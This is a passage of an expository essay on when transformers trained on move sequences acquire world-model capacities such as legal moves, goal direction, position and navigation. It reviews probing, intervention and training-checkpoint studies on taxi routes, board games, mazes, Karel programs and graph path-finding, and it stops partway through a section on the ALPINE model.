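# The order in which transformers acquire world-model capacities: legal moves, goal direction, position and navigation

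## What it means for one capacity to emerge before another

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) followed a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, while it learned to continue taxi routes through Manhattan. The model predicted legal turns well before the researchers could reliably read its exact position from its internal activity.

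That order is a little odd, since the taxi's location determines which turns are legal. Researchers use the term *world model* for whatever inside a network represents the environment behind its training data, such as the board behind a list of chess moves or the streets behind a list of turns. The network never sees the board or the streets, so any such model is implicit, and it may well form in pieces. Whether one piece formed before another depends on what one measures and which point on a rising curve one counts as the time it formed.

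### Learning a town from lists of turns

Suppose a town has sixteen intersections, in four columns labelled A to D from west to east and four rows numbered 1 to 4 from south to north. Two-way streets join neighbouring intersections. A ride from A1 to D3 might enter the training data as its origin and destination (A1, D3), five moves (N, E, E, N, E) and a stop marker. The Manhattan data have the same form, but with eight compass directions instead of four.

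Each item in the list is a token. In *next-token prediction* the network receives the beginning of a ride and outputs a probability for every token that could follow. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that the token that really came next gets more probability. Over a whole ride it reduces the loss

$$L = -\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

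After A1, D3, N, E the taxi stands at B2. If the rides in the data wander at random, each of the four directions sometimes comes next, and the network gets the lowest loss by matching its probabilities to their frequencies in the data. At B1, on the southern edge, S never comes next, so any probability the network places on S raises its loss. Training therefore favours legal moves even though nobody labels them as legal.

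Inside the network each token has a vector, 384 numbers long in the run above, which 48 layers amend in turn. This vector is the *residual stream*. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update at layer $\ell$ (leaving out a rescaling step) as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell,$$

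where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP, a small network of its own, transforms each token's vector in place. Because layers add to the stream, something that layer 10 writes can still be there at layer 30. That makes it a convenient place to look for a position or a direction.

A *checkpoint* is a copy of the model's weights saved after a given number of training steps. Running the same test on every checkpoint gives a curve that shows how the result changes during training. Beckmann and colleagues did this at twelve checkpoints spread over 300,000 steps. Barez and colleagues point out that the same information can sit along different directions at different checkpoints, so a probe fitted to one checkpoint works worse on another. Beckmann and colleagues also chose the layer for each measure by looking at the finished model, which is a sensible way to keep the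 curves comparable. But if position was easier to read from a different layer at an early checkpoint, the curve would understate how well that checkpoint represented it.

### Five capacities

Suppose the taxi has made the first two moves of that ride and stands at B2, with D3 still ahead. (Talk of what a model "knows" is shorthand for what its activations carry or what its output depends on, and these can come apart.)

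*Knowing the legal moves* means favouring exactly the moves that the streets allow. The sixteen intersections have only nine different sets of legal moves, and B2, B3, C2 and C3 all allow all four directions. A model can therefore have the right set of moves but the wrong intersection. This mistake doesn't affect the current move but may cause an error on the next. One step west from B2 puts the taxi on the edge of town, where a second step west is illegal, while from C2 both steps are legal.

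*Knowing the goal's direction* means representing the bearing from the current position to the destination. D3 is two blocks east and one north of B2. From A2 it is three blocks east and one north, which is nearly the same bearing, so here too a model can know the rough direction without knowing its exact position. It also doesn't need to know which streets exist.

*Knowing the current intersection*, or localisation, means telling B2 apart from the fifteen others and continuing to do so as the ride unfolds.

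*Knowing where each street leads* is a further capacity. A map requires more than a list of the permitted exits at every corner; it must also include where each exit leads, such as that going E from B2 ends at C2. This is trivial in a town with such a regular layout, but it has to be learned in Manhattan.

*Completing a journey*, or navigation success, means staying on real streets all the way and reaching D3. It leans on several of the other capacities at once and it is unforgiving. If each move is legal with probability 0.9, independently of the rest, a ten-move ride stays on the streets about 35% of the time. At 0.99 the figure is about 90%. (Beckmann and colleagues group legal moves and goal direction under the heading "navigation", which a reader can easily mistake for navigation success.)

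### What behaviour can establish

The easiest evidence to collect is the model's output, which involves letting the model pick a move and checking it against the street plan. The result should be compared with chance, since a program that picks one of the four directions at random makes a legal move 75% of the time, averaged over the town's intersections. A stricter test is whether the model can identify the whole set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues count every move to which the model gives more than 3% probability as one it treats as legal, and score a success only when the resulting set matches the true one exactly. Always guessing the most common set in Manhattan scores 9.6% on that test.

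Behaviour can show that a model is able to do something, but it is much weaker evidence of why a model fails. Suppose the model makes an illegal turn south at B1. It may never have learned which moves B1 allows, or it may have learned them but its activations at that moment represented the taxi as being at B2. The illegal move looks the same in both cases, so Beckmann and colleagues examined the network's internals.

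### What reading the activations can establish

A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations. To build a probe for position, the researcher runs the model on many rides, records the residual stream $h$ at some layer, and labels each recording with the true intersection. A linear probe learns a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ so that the largest entry of $Wh + b$ corresponds to that intersection. The probe's score is its accuracy on rides not used in training.

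The *centroid direction* does a similar job with nothing but averages. Take the mean activation $c_v$ over all recorded visits to intersection $v$, subtract the mean $\bar c$ over all intersections, and you have

$$u_v = c_v - \bar c.$$

To read a new activation, find the intersection whose mean lies nearest.

High probe accuracy shows that a property can be decoded from the model's activations, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes this problem to the probe and the model being trained separately, so the probe's success reflects what is in the activations without taking the model's own task into account. He describes an experiment in which he and two colleagues trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example and so could not help with the task. Probes could still recover the property from those models.

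The taxi work shows the same gap. Beckmann and colleagues compared probe directions with centroid directions in a model trained on shortest routes. The probe directions were far better for reading position (92.3% against 53.9%), but when used to change the model's encoded position, they produced the expected next move less often than the centroid directions did (20.5% of cases against 35.5%).

A probe score means little without the score of an untrained model of the same design, because a probe can partly recover position even from a network with random weights. In the sixteen-intersection town, position is the origin plus the net number of steps east and north. A random network still mixes its input tokens, so its activations carry a rough tally of the moves, from which a linear probe can roughly estimate position. In the large taxi model, a linear readout recovered the latitude and longitude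 of intersections with an $R^2$ of 0.988 (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always guessing the average). On a randomly initialised copy, it still reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) made the same comparison for a model of the board game Othello, and its untrained network also beat chance.

Another control tests the probe itself by retraining it on shuffled labels. Any accuracy that remains comes from memorising. Belinkov reports that linear probes tend to pass this test and more flexible ones often do worse, which is a reason to prefer simple probes.

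Low probe scores make it hard to tell which capacity emerged first. Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from a weak probe that a property is absent. If a probe can first read position late in training, that strictly shows only when position became readable to that probe at that layer.

### What interventions can establish

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, change the activation and watch the output. One way is to delete. If $w$ is the direction that carries the property, replace $h$ with

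$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

and see what breaks. If something breaks, and deleting a random direction breaks nothing, the deleted information probably mattered. If nothing breaks, the result is murkier, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

The other way is to substitute, and this is the basis of the position edit. Put the goal at C3. From B3 the taxi has to go east to reach it; from C2 it has to go north. Drive the taxi to B3, and at the last move subtract the centroid direction for B3 from the residual stream and add the one for C2:

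$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, u_{C2} - \beta\, u_{B3},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the edit. If the model now predicts north, then the encoded position is steering its choice. This too needs its controls, namely the same ride without an edit and the same edit with randomly chosen intersections. They matter most at early checkpoints, where a half-trained model may predict north for no good reason.

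Interventions are the strongest of the three kinds of evidence, but an edit can disturb several things at once. Barez and colleagues also caution that successful steering shows causal influence without revealing the mechanism.

### Turning a curve into a date

None of these measures switches from absent to present. They climb, and somebody has to decide which point on the slope counts as the date. Two simple criteria are the first step at which a measure passes half of its final value, and the first step at which it passes 90% of it. They can disagree about which of two skills came first. Here are two invented curves, in per cent of final value:

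| Training step | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual skill | 30 | 55 | 72 | 78 | 92 | 100 |
| Abrupt skill | 2 | 10 | 70 | 93 | 98 | 100 |

The gradual skill reaches the half-way criterion first, at step 2,000 compared with 4,000 for the abrupt skill. The order reverses under the 90% criterion, which the abrupt skill reaches at step 5,000 and the gradual skill at 8,000. Both orders are valid, because the half-way criterion marks when a skill was under way and the 90% criterion marks when it was nearly complete. An order that holds under both criteria deserves more trust than one that holds under only one.

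Earlier research on how language models learn words used half-way dating. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) dates a word to the training step at which the model's surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the word) has fallen half-way from chance to its lowest value. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) also averages the date over cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95. Averaging gives a steadier number, but it would hide the reversal in the table.

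The half-of-final rule should count only the gain over chance. A blind guesser in the sixteen-intersection town makes legal moves 75% of the time, so without this correction it would count as having acquired legality before training began. Beckmann and colleagues score goal direction this way, measuring how far the error falls below the 90° average for random guessing.

A measure can also have a threshold built into it. One of their position scores is the share of intersections that they can decode with at least 90% accuracy. If every intersection in the small town were decoded correctly 85% of the time, this score would be zero out of sixteen, but with a 50% threshold it would be sixteen out of sixteen. They report both versions, which helps because the choice of threshold can greatly change when position appears to emerge, even if the model is the same. Completion rates for long journeys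 can have a similar effect. A long journey requires many correct moves, so the completion rate can lag behind the quality of single moves and then rise sharply. Barez and colleagues accept that metrics of this kind explain some reported cases of sudden emergence, but not all, because sharp changes also appear in continuous measures.

The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely we can date a capacity's emergence. If a measure is below the threshold at one checkpoint and above it at the next, it crossed somewhere in between. Dates can also vary between runs. According to the work that Barez and colleagues survey, capabilities generally emerge at similar stages across random seeds (the starting numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its data), but some runs differ substantially. The taxi run used only one seed, so we can't tell from it how much its dates would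 vary.

### "Earlier than" is not "needed for"

If legal moves reliably emerge before position, the model may have built the second capacity on the first. But legal moves may instead be easier to learn, or help predict more tokens. In that case, both capacities could develop in parallel at different speeds, without either contributing to the other.

Interventions on a finished model do not establish which capacity emerged first. When Beckmann and colleagues deleted the goal's direction from the large taxi model, its moves stayed legal, but it mostly failed to reach distant goals. So legal moves do not depend on the goal's direction in that model at the end of training. They may have depended on it earlier, because networks sometimes keep a capability while replacing the parts that carry it out.

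Evidence about how a capacity forms has to come from intervening in its formation. Barez and colleagues give the example of induction heads, attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. They form in the same short window of training in which models get much better at using their context, but the timing alone doesn't show that one causes the other. So the researchers who found this changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. One-layer models then gained an ability they otherwise never develop, and deeper models improved earlier. In another case, suppressing a syntactic attention pattern during training delayed the grammatical ability that normally follows it.

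To test this with taxi rides, researchers could train one model on ordinary rides and a second on the same rides with the destination token blanked out, leaving it far less information for building a compass. If position becomes readable at the same point in training in both models, learning position did not depend on the compass. If it becomes readable later or never in the second model, the case for dependence is much stronger, though blanking the destination also changes the prediction task. Beckmann and colleagues tracked the capacities without blocking any of them, and write only that the early ones "may provide a foundation" for learning the map's precise structure.

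## 2021 to 2024: world state and performance appear to rise together

The first studies of implicit world models mostly looked at networks that had finished training. Board games suited these studies because a program can replay any list of moves and work out the exact position after each one, so researchers can check the network against it.

### Boards behind the moves

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games written as pairs of squares, where f1b5 means that the piece on f1 moves to b5. Each square is one token, so the researchers could test the model's state tracking without a probe. They gave it the first moves of a game followed by f1 alone, and took its next token as a prediction of where the piece on f1 would move. If a bishop stands on f1 and the model predicts g1, which is not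 on a diagonal from f1, it has probably lost track of the type of piece. If it predicts g2 while a pawn of the same side stands there, it has probably lost track of the pawn.

To ask only where the pieces are, they added piece letters to some of the moves in the training games. At test time they ended an unfinished game with N, for knight, and accepted any square that held a knight free to move. On 1,000 positions from 51 to 100 moves into a game, the model trained on 200,000 games always named a legal square. Training sets of 15,000 and 50,000 games were not enough for that. (These are separate finished models, though, and a model that saw less data isn't the same thing as an early checkpoint of a model that saw more.)

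In Othello, a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A square can change colour many times, so its current colour depends on much of the game so far. Li and colleagues trained their 8-layer Othello model on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, against 93.29% for the untrained network. A copy trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorising, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every training game that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. The model trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of 0.02%.

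Li and colleagues then trained probes to identify the state of each board square from the model's activations. Probes with one hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 25% when trained on a network with random weights. Linear probes misclassified at least 20%, only slightly fewer than on the untrained network. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

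To test whether the model uses this board, they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed a board with one disc changed. They repeated the adjustment at every layer from a chosen one upwards, because later layers would otherwise restore the old board from unedited activations. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The unedited model averages 2.7 errors per position (missed legal moves plus predicted illegal ones) when scored against the altered board's legal moves, and the edited model averages 0.12.

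Those averages come from *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023), which studied the same network and found that it does represent the board linearly. Li and colleagues had labelled each square as black, white or empty, whereas Nanda and colleagues labelled it as the current player's, the opponent's or empty. This change raised the best linear probe's accuracy from 75% to 99.6%. It also made editing the board representation much simpler. Adding a "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream left only 0.10 errors per position.

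The choice of labels can change when, or whether, a capacity seems to appear during training. If someone had run the black-or-white linear probe on every checkpoint of that training run, its accuracy would have levelled off at about 75%, and the board would have seemed never to form properly. On the same checkpoints, the mine-or-yours probe would have shown the board forming almost perfectly.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the method to chess, using 16 million games between human players. His models read one character at a time. The 16-layer model made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of a square from its activations with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for an untrained copy. He then chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction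 from the residual stream. This raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without the piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. The remaining 8% of moves, which were illegal, may partly reflect crude edits, since deleting one pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the model's activations.

A linear probe can also detect whether a move is legal. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) returned to the Othello model trained on random games and sorted illegal moves by the rule they break: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping anything, or making a move that is legal only for the other player. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, the probe told them apart about 94% of the time, and a linear board probe at the same layer was about 99.4% accurate. When Cao and colleagues let the model generate 1,000 whole games, 885 contained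 no illegal move. Because the model has 58 chances per game to make an illegal move, an error rate of about 0.2% per move is enough to produce one in 11.5% of games. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% was also per move, but they took the model's top prediction, while Cao and colleagues sampled moves from its probabilities.

### Why the end of training cannot give an order

By the end of training, the Othello network predicts legal moves and represents the board almost perfectly. It could have got there by learning the board first or by starting with rough rules for which moves tend to come next, so we can't tell the order from its final weights.

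Nanda and colleagues looked at order across layers rather than over training. They compared the first layer at which the whole board could be read without error with the first at which the legal moves were all correct. From about the middle of the game onwards, the moves often came first. They suggest that a simpler rule may be enough late in the game, when few squares are empty and an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. The model still used the board in late positions, since editing its representation of the board changed the predicted moves, with 0.11 errors per position. It may well have two ways to find a legal move, one of which doesn't need the complete board.

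That makes it plausible for a network to learn legal moves before it represents the board accurately, but it isn't evidence that this one did. The layers run in sequence within a single prediction, but training adjusts all of them at every step, so a late layer could develop before an early one. The depth at which an accurate board appears also varies with the network's design. Karvonen's 8-layer model had one by layer 6, and his 16-layer model only by layer 12.

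### Checkers: legal moves through training, the board only at the end

Joshi, Sharma and Modi (2024), in *CheckersGPT*, came close to studying the order in which capacities appear. They trained models of one, two, four and eight layers on 22,607 human games of checkers. At eight checkpoints, they had each model generate 100 games, stopping each game at its first invalid character, and counted the legal moves and the fully legal games.

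| Training step | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves, 8 layers | 189 | 1,034 | 3,482 | 3,913 | 4,595 | 4,576 | 4,733 | 4,808 |
| Fully legal games, 8 layers | 0% | 0% | 33% | 54% | 86% | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| Fully legal games, 2 layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6% | 93% |

At step 1,000, the eight-layer model averaged ten legal moves before its first error but completed no game without an error. The average number of legal moves passed half its final value between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while the share of fully legal games passed half its final value between steps 5,000 and 10,000. Both rows measure the same capacity on the same generated games, so the difference in timing comes entirely from the stricter scoring of whole games.

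Depth had a far larger effect on when a model passed the half-way mark. The two-layer model passed it between steps 300,000 and 600,000, taking at least thirty times as many steps as the eight-layer model, and the one-layer model never passed it.

The board is missing from this table because Joshi and colleagues reported probe scores only for finished models. In the eight-layer model, the best layer scored 86.6%, compared with 75.7% for an untrained model. Without probe scores at the other checkpoints, we can't tell whether the board became readable before step 5,000, when the share of legal moves was rising quickly, or long afterwards.

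They also trained a model on 16 million games of random moves. Its board was just as readable, with 87.2% at the best layer, but even after 600,000 steps it generated only on the order of a hundred valid moves. One wrong character ends a game under this scoring, so the model may have failed more because of the notation than the rules. The result still counts against the idea that a board representation and legal moves must appear together.

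### Two maze models through training

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, did run probes across checkpoints. Unlike the board games, their task includes the map in the input. Each training item lists the connections between neighbouring cells of a maze in random order, then gives a start, a target and the shortest path between them. Every item has a new maze, so the model can't store one map in its weights and has to piece the maze together from the list each time.

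They followed two models. The smaller one had about 1.2 million parameters (weights) and trained on mazes of corridors without forks. The larger one had about 9.6 million and trained on mazes with forks. For every cell and each of the four directions, they trained a linear probe to predict whether there was a wall. All the probes read the residual stream at a single token, the marker that opens the path. At that point the model has read the whole maze but hasn't yet written a step.

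In the finished larger model, the probes at layer 2 were over 90% accurate. Blind guessing also does fairly well here. A six-by-six maze without loops has 144 combinations of cell and direction. Of these, 24 face the outer wall, and 70 of the remaining 120 are open. Always guessing "wall" at the edge and "open" everywhere else would therefore be right about 65% of the time.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues then trained new sets of probes on the saved checkpoints of both models. In the larger model, the probes' ability to decode the maze improved fastest during the same periods that the model's path-finding improved most sharply. The researchers call this coincidence "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that representing the maze helps the model solve it. The smaller model never formed a clear linear representation of the maze.

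The contrast between the models is hard to interpret because they differ in size, mazes, amount of training and which tokens counted towards the loss. The smaller model's task may not have required a map. In a corridor without forks, most steps only require finding which neighbouring cell is open. In that model, Ivanitskiy and colleagues found an attention head that looks mostly at cells one step away along the open passages. Such a head could supply legal next steps directly from the list of connections, without a representation of the whole maze. They did not test this by disabling the head, so its role is a reasonable guess.

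A wider comparison of trained models further weakens the link between maps and performance. Some models solved mazes well even though linear probes couldn't recover the maze from them, and only the very best models both solved mazes well and had a maze the probes could recover. Where the probes failed, the maze might still have been present in a form they missed, as happened with the Othello board.

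Models also sometimes reached the goal without moving legally. When Ivanitskiy and colleagues gave the smaller model six-by-six mazes with forks, a kind it had not trained on, it ended on the target cell 94.5% of the time, but only 37.5% of its paths stayed within the open passages. The larger model scored 99.2% and 84.0%. Ending on the target is easy in this task because the prompt names the target cell and the model can write any cell next, including one on the far side of a wall. A taxi model that outputs compass moves cannot reach its destination just by naming it. The order in which a model learns to move legally and to reach the goal may therefore depend heavily on what it outputs.

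### Karel programs: three phases of training

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) provides the most detailed record from these years of a world state forming during training. Jin and Rinard used Karel, a teaching language in which short programs steer a robot around an eight-by-eight grid with obstacles. Their version has five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

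Each training item shows five grids before a program runs, the same five grids afterwards, and then the program itself, which is six to ten operations long. Jin and Rinard trained a model with 350 million parameters on 500,000 such programs. The training data did not include the grids between operations. They tested the model on 10,000 new sets of before-and-after grids and counted a generated program as correct if it turned every starting grid in the set into the matching final grid.

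They divide the run into three phases. During *babbling*, the first half of training, accuracy stayed near 10% and the output was repetitive. About a fifth of the way through training, the model answered every task with the same program, which picks up a marker nine times. During *syntax acquisition*, from 50% to 75% of training, the model's programs became much more varied and it got better at predicting the tokens of the reference programs, but accuracy rose only from 10% to 25%. During *semantics acquisition*, the last quarter, the variety of programs hardly changed and accuracy climbed to 92.4%.

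Syntax acquisition has little in common with learning the legal moves. Jin and Rinard restricted the output to program tokens, so every program was well formed throughout training. Karel also has no illegal operations, since a robot that tries to move into an obstacle stays where it is. So this run can't show whether legality comes before position, though it does show that the model produced programs with roughly the right mix of operations well before it produced the right programs.

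Jin and Rinard recorded the model's activations as it wrote programs, about every 4,000 steps, or 5% of training. Each time, they trained new probes to predict the robot's position relative to its starting point, the direction it faced, and whether an obstacle stood in front of it. They combined the three accuracies into one score, the geometric mean (the cube root of their product), which they call *semantic content*. This score reached its lowest point during syntax acquisition and then rose along with the share of correct programs. Over the second half of training, the two correlated with an $R^2$ of 0.90 for linear probes, and of 0.89 and 0.82 for two more flexible kinds. Probes for the robot's state one and two operations ahead followed the same pattern, with an $R^2$ of 0.88 and 0.87.

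Before that low point the score was erratic and sometimes high, because a probe has almost nothing to work out if the model writes the same program every time. Jin and Rinard dealt with this by swapping the meanings of "turn left" and "turn right", rerunning the model's programs under the new meanings, and training new probes on the old activations. If the activations held only a list of the operations written so far, a probe should learn either set of meanings equally well. At the end of training, the linear probe's score was 63.2% with the true meanings, 57.3% with the swapped ones, and 53.1% when the meanings of all five operations were reassigned.

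The gap between true and swapped meanings was close to zero during babbling and at the start of the middle phase, and became clearly positive only around the last phase. This is better evidence than the raw curve that the model's representation of the robot's state formed late, at about the time the model began to write correct programs. The gap is small for the most flexible probe (82.3% against 80.6%), perhaps because such a probe can learn to undo the mirroring of a path.

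Jin and Rinard give position, direction and obstacle separately in an appendix, but only for the end of training. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Probe | Operations so far | Position | Direction | Obstacle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 85.0 | 46.7 | 73.7 |
| Linear | 8 | 57.1 | 51.7 | 76.0 |
| Two-layer | 1 | 93.3 | 89.1 | 79.5 |
| Two-layer | 8 | 62.9 | 75.0 | 80.2 |

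No feature is consistently the easiest to read. Position is easiest after one operation and obstacles are easiest after eight, while direction is either the worst or the second best depending on the probe. The columns also have different baselines, because there are four directions but only two answers about an obstacle. After one operation the robot usually hasn't moved, so if the five operations were equally common, a probe that always answered "still at the start" would be right at least 80% of the time. The table therefore doesn't establish an order of difficulty or of learning.

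### Testing the "lockstep" reading

Jin and Rinard describe the robot's state as emerging "in lockstep" with the ability to write correct programs. The curves rise over the same stretch of training, but that isn't enough to show that they rise in lockstep.

Averaging is one reason the three features can appear to advance together. Their geometric mean is 60.8% if they stand at 90%, 50% and 50%, and also if they stand at 60%, 61% and 61.5%. The combined score could therefore be the same whether all three were advancing together or one was nearly finished and the other two had barely started.

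The correlation has its own weakness, because almost any two curves that both climb from low to high will correlate strongly. The second half of the Karel run contains only about ten snapshots. Here is an invented accuracy curve over ten snapshots, with a copy that trails it by two:

| Snapshot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early curve | 10 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 90 | 92 |
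| Late curve | 10 | 10 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 |

The $R^2$ between the two curves is 0.86, well inside the range that Jin and Rinard report. With a delay of one snapshot it would be 0.96, higher than any of their values. Their correlations are therefore compatible with a lag of two snapshots, which is about 8,000 steps, or a tenth of the run. The $R^2$ is also the same whichever curve lags. The robot's state could have become readable first and made correct programs possible, or the model could have started to get programs right by a cruder method and formed a cleaner state afterwards.

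The maze result has the same limits and comes from a single model, in which the two curves rose together. Both studies make it unlikely that the world state was fully formed long before performance improved, or appeared only long after. They don't show which came first during the period when both were rising.

For Karel, much of the missing information must once have existed, because computing the geometric mean requires the accuracies for position, direction and obstacle at every snapshot. Plotting the three accuracies separately, each relative to its own baseline, would have given a first look at which rose earliest.

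## 2024 and 2025: models learn valid steps before they learn to reach goals

In the maze and Karel runs, the model's representation of the world state and its performance improved over the same stretch of training, and the training curves could not show which improved first. Graph navigation allows a cleaner test. Researchers can check whether each step follows an edge of the graph and whether the last step reaches the goal, so they can track the two skills separately throughout training.

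### Missteps fall before planning failures

Khona, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers to find paths through directed acyclic graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by one-way edges, with no route that returns to its starting node. Each graph had 200 nodes and was one of two types. In the first, the nodes have a fixed order and each has a 5% chance of an edge to each later node, which gives about 1,000 edges, or about five per node on average. In the second, the nodes are divided into ten layers of 20, and edges run only from one layer to the next.

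Each training item names the goal first, then the start, then every node along one path, and ends with a token meaning that a path exists. In this format, the ride from A1 to D3 through the sixteen-intersection town would be

*goal: D3, A1, A2, B2, C2, C3, D3, path*

whereas a taxi ride records compass moves instead of the intersections they lead to. (The town's two-way streets don't form an acyclic graph, but the format would be the same.) The graph itself never appears in the input, so the model has to store it in its weights, unlike the maze models, which received a new map with every item. To make sure that the model could learn the whole graph, Khona and colleagues included every edge in the training data as a path of length one. They held back many pairs of start and goal for testing.

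A path can go wrong in two ways. Take a graph of four nodes in which A leads to B and to C, B leads to D, and C leads nowhere, and suppose the model has to get from A to D. If it writes A, D, it has made a *misstep*, because the graph has no edge from A to D. If it writes A, C and stops, every step is valid but the path ends in the wrong place, which is a *planning failure*. For a graph $G$, a goal $X_g$ and a generated path $X_s, X_1, \ldots, X_t$, the definitions are

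$$\text{misstep: } (X_k, X_{k+1}) \notin G \text{ for some } k, \qquad \text{planning failure: } X_t \neq X_g.$$

The path A, D contains a misstep but no planning failure, because it ends at the goal. Neither error implies the other, so the rate of each can follow its own curve during training.

Khona and colleagues plotted both error rates over training for a two-layer model, averaging three runs with different random seeds. Missteps fell first, and planning failures began to fall at around step 200, or after about 12,800 training sequences at the paper's usual batch size of 64.

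The model had to learn a good deal about the graph to choose valid steps so early. In a graph with 200 nodes and 1,000 edges, a randomly chosen next node is valid only about 2.5% of the time.

The model in the graph task could also easily have learned the two skills in the opposite order, by copying the goal from the prompt straight away. This would have been a misstep but not a planning failure, much as the smaller maze model often crossed walls to reach its target in unfamiliar mazes. The output format therefore doesn't guarantee that valid steps come first, so the order observed in the graph task is a finding about this model and its data.

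Some of the delay in planning may still come from scoring whole paths, just as scoring whole games contributed to the delay in checkers. The effect may be especially strong in an acyclic graph, where the model can't turn back from a bad choice. In the four-node graph, a model that has moved from A to C can only stop at the wrong node or invent an edge. To see how much the scoring matters, researchers could score single steps, for example by counting how many valid steps leave the goal within reach.

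The experiment also does not test localisation. Every token in the path names a node, so the model receives its current position as input at every step. Khona and colleagues did not decode position from the activations, and doing so would have revealed little beyond what the input already contained.

The format also combines two capacities that are separate in taxi rides. A taxi model can learn that east is legal at B2 without learning that east leads to C2. A graph model has to write the name of the next node, so it can't make a valid step without having learned where an edge leads. Avoiding missteps in this task therefore requires something like both legal moves and street connections, and the fact that models learn to do it early doesn't show when either capacity would appear alone.

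### How the graph model combines validity and the goal

To see how a trained model picks its next node, Khona and colleagues reduced the network to a single attention layer with one head and no MLP. Its attention fell mostly on two tokens, the goal and the current node. They then replaced the network with a much simpler procedure:

1. Take the vector that the attention layer reads from the goal token, $v_g$, and the one it reads from the current node, $v_{\text{current}}$.
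2. Add them to get $v = v_g + v_{\text{current}}$.
3. Move to the node whose embedding (the vector that stands for its token) has the largest inner product with $v$.

This procedure was 99.8% accurate on 500 held-out pairs of start and goal, compared with 99.6% for the full one-layer model. On 2,000 pairs, the two produced identical paths more than 75% of the time.

The two vectors correspond to two parts of the prediction problem. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the next node is $x'$, given the current node $x$ and the goal $g$, satisfies

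$$\log P(x' \mid x, g) = \log P(x' \mid x) + \log P(g \mid x', x) - \log P(g \mid x).$$

Khona and colleagues call the first term on the right the model's knowledge of the world. It depends only on the edges, and for a perfect predictor it rules out every node that $x$ has no edge to. They call the second term goal-directed behaviour. It favours nodes from which a path is likely to end at the goal. The third term is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the choice.

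They also found that the inner product between $v_g$ and a candidate's embedding tends to be larger when the candidate is fewer steps from the goal along the graph. This gives the graph model a rough measure of distance, which helps explain why it tends to choose short paths even though its training data contain longer ones. The goal compass in the taxi model is similar, but it uses a bearing instead of a distance.

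This analysis describes a trained network, so it can't show when the network learned either term. It does suggest that, until around step 200, the model may have had a usable edge term but only a weak goal term. Repeating the analysis at checkpoints from the first few hundred steps would test this directly.

### ALPINE: one matrix for edges and another for reachability

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *ALPINE*, worked out mathematically how training could put these two kinds of knowledge into a transformer's weights. Their training items name the source, the target and then the path, so a route from A to D through B would be A, D, A, B, D. They start from a path-finding procedure that a programmer might write, using two tables of zeros and ones:

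- The *adjacency matrix* $A$ has $A_{i,k} = 1$ if there is an edge from node $i$ to node $k$.
- The *reachability matrix* $R$ has $R_{t,k} = 1$ if some path leads from node $k$ to target $t$.

At node $i$, the procedure lists every node $k$ with $A_{i,k} = 1$ and $R_{t,k} = 1$, picks one at random, moves there and repeats until it reaches the target $t$. With correct tables, it always finds a valid path. An adjacency error causes an invalid step, and a reachability error leads the path into a part of the graph from which it can no longer reach $t$.

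Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can carry out this procedure almost without error if its vectors have about as many entries as there are nodes. But a network that can hold both tables won't necessarily learn them, so they also studied training by gradient descent.

For this they simplified the transformer until they could write down its gradients. Attention always points at the target token, and each node has a coordinate of its own. The model then holds two tables of adjustable weights, $W^M$ for the current node and $W^V$ for the target, and adds one entry from each to score a candidate:

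$$p(k \mid i, t) = \frac{\exp\left(W^M_{i,k} + W^V_{t,k}\right)}{\sum_{\ell} \exp\left(W^M_{i,\ell} + W^V_{t,\ell}\right)}.$$

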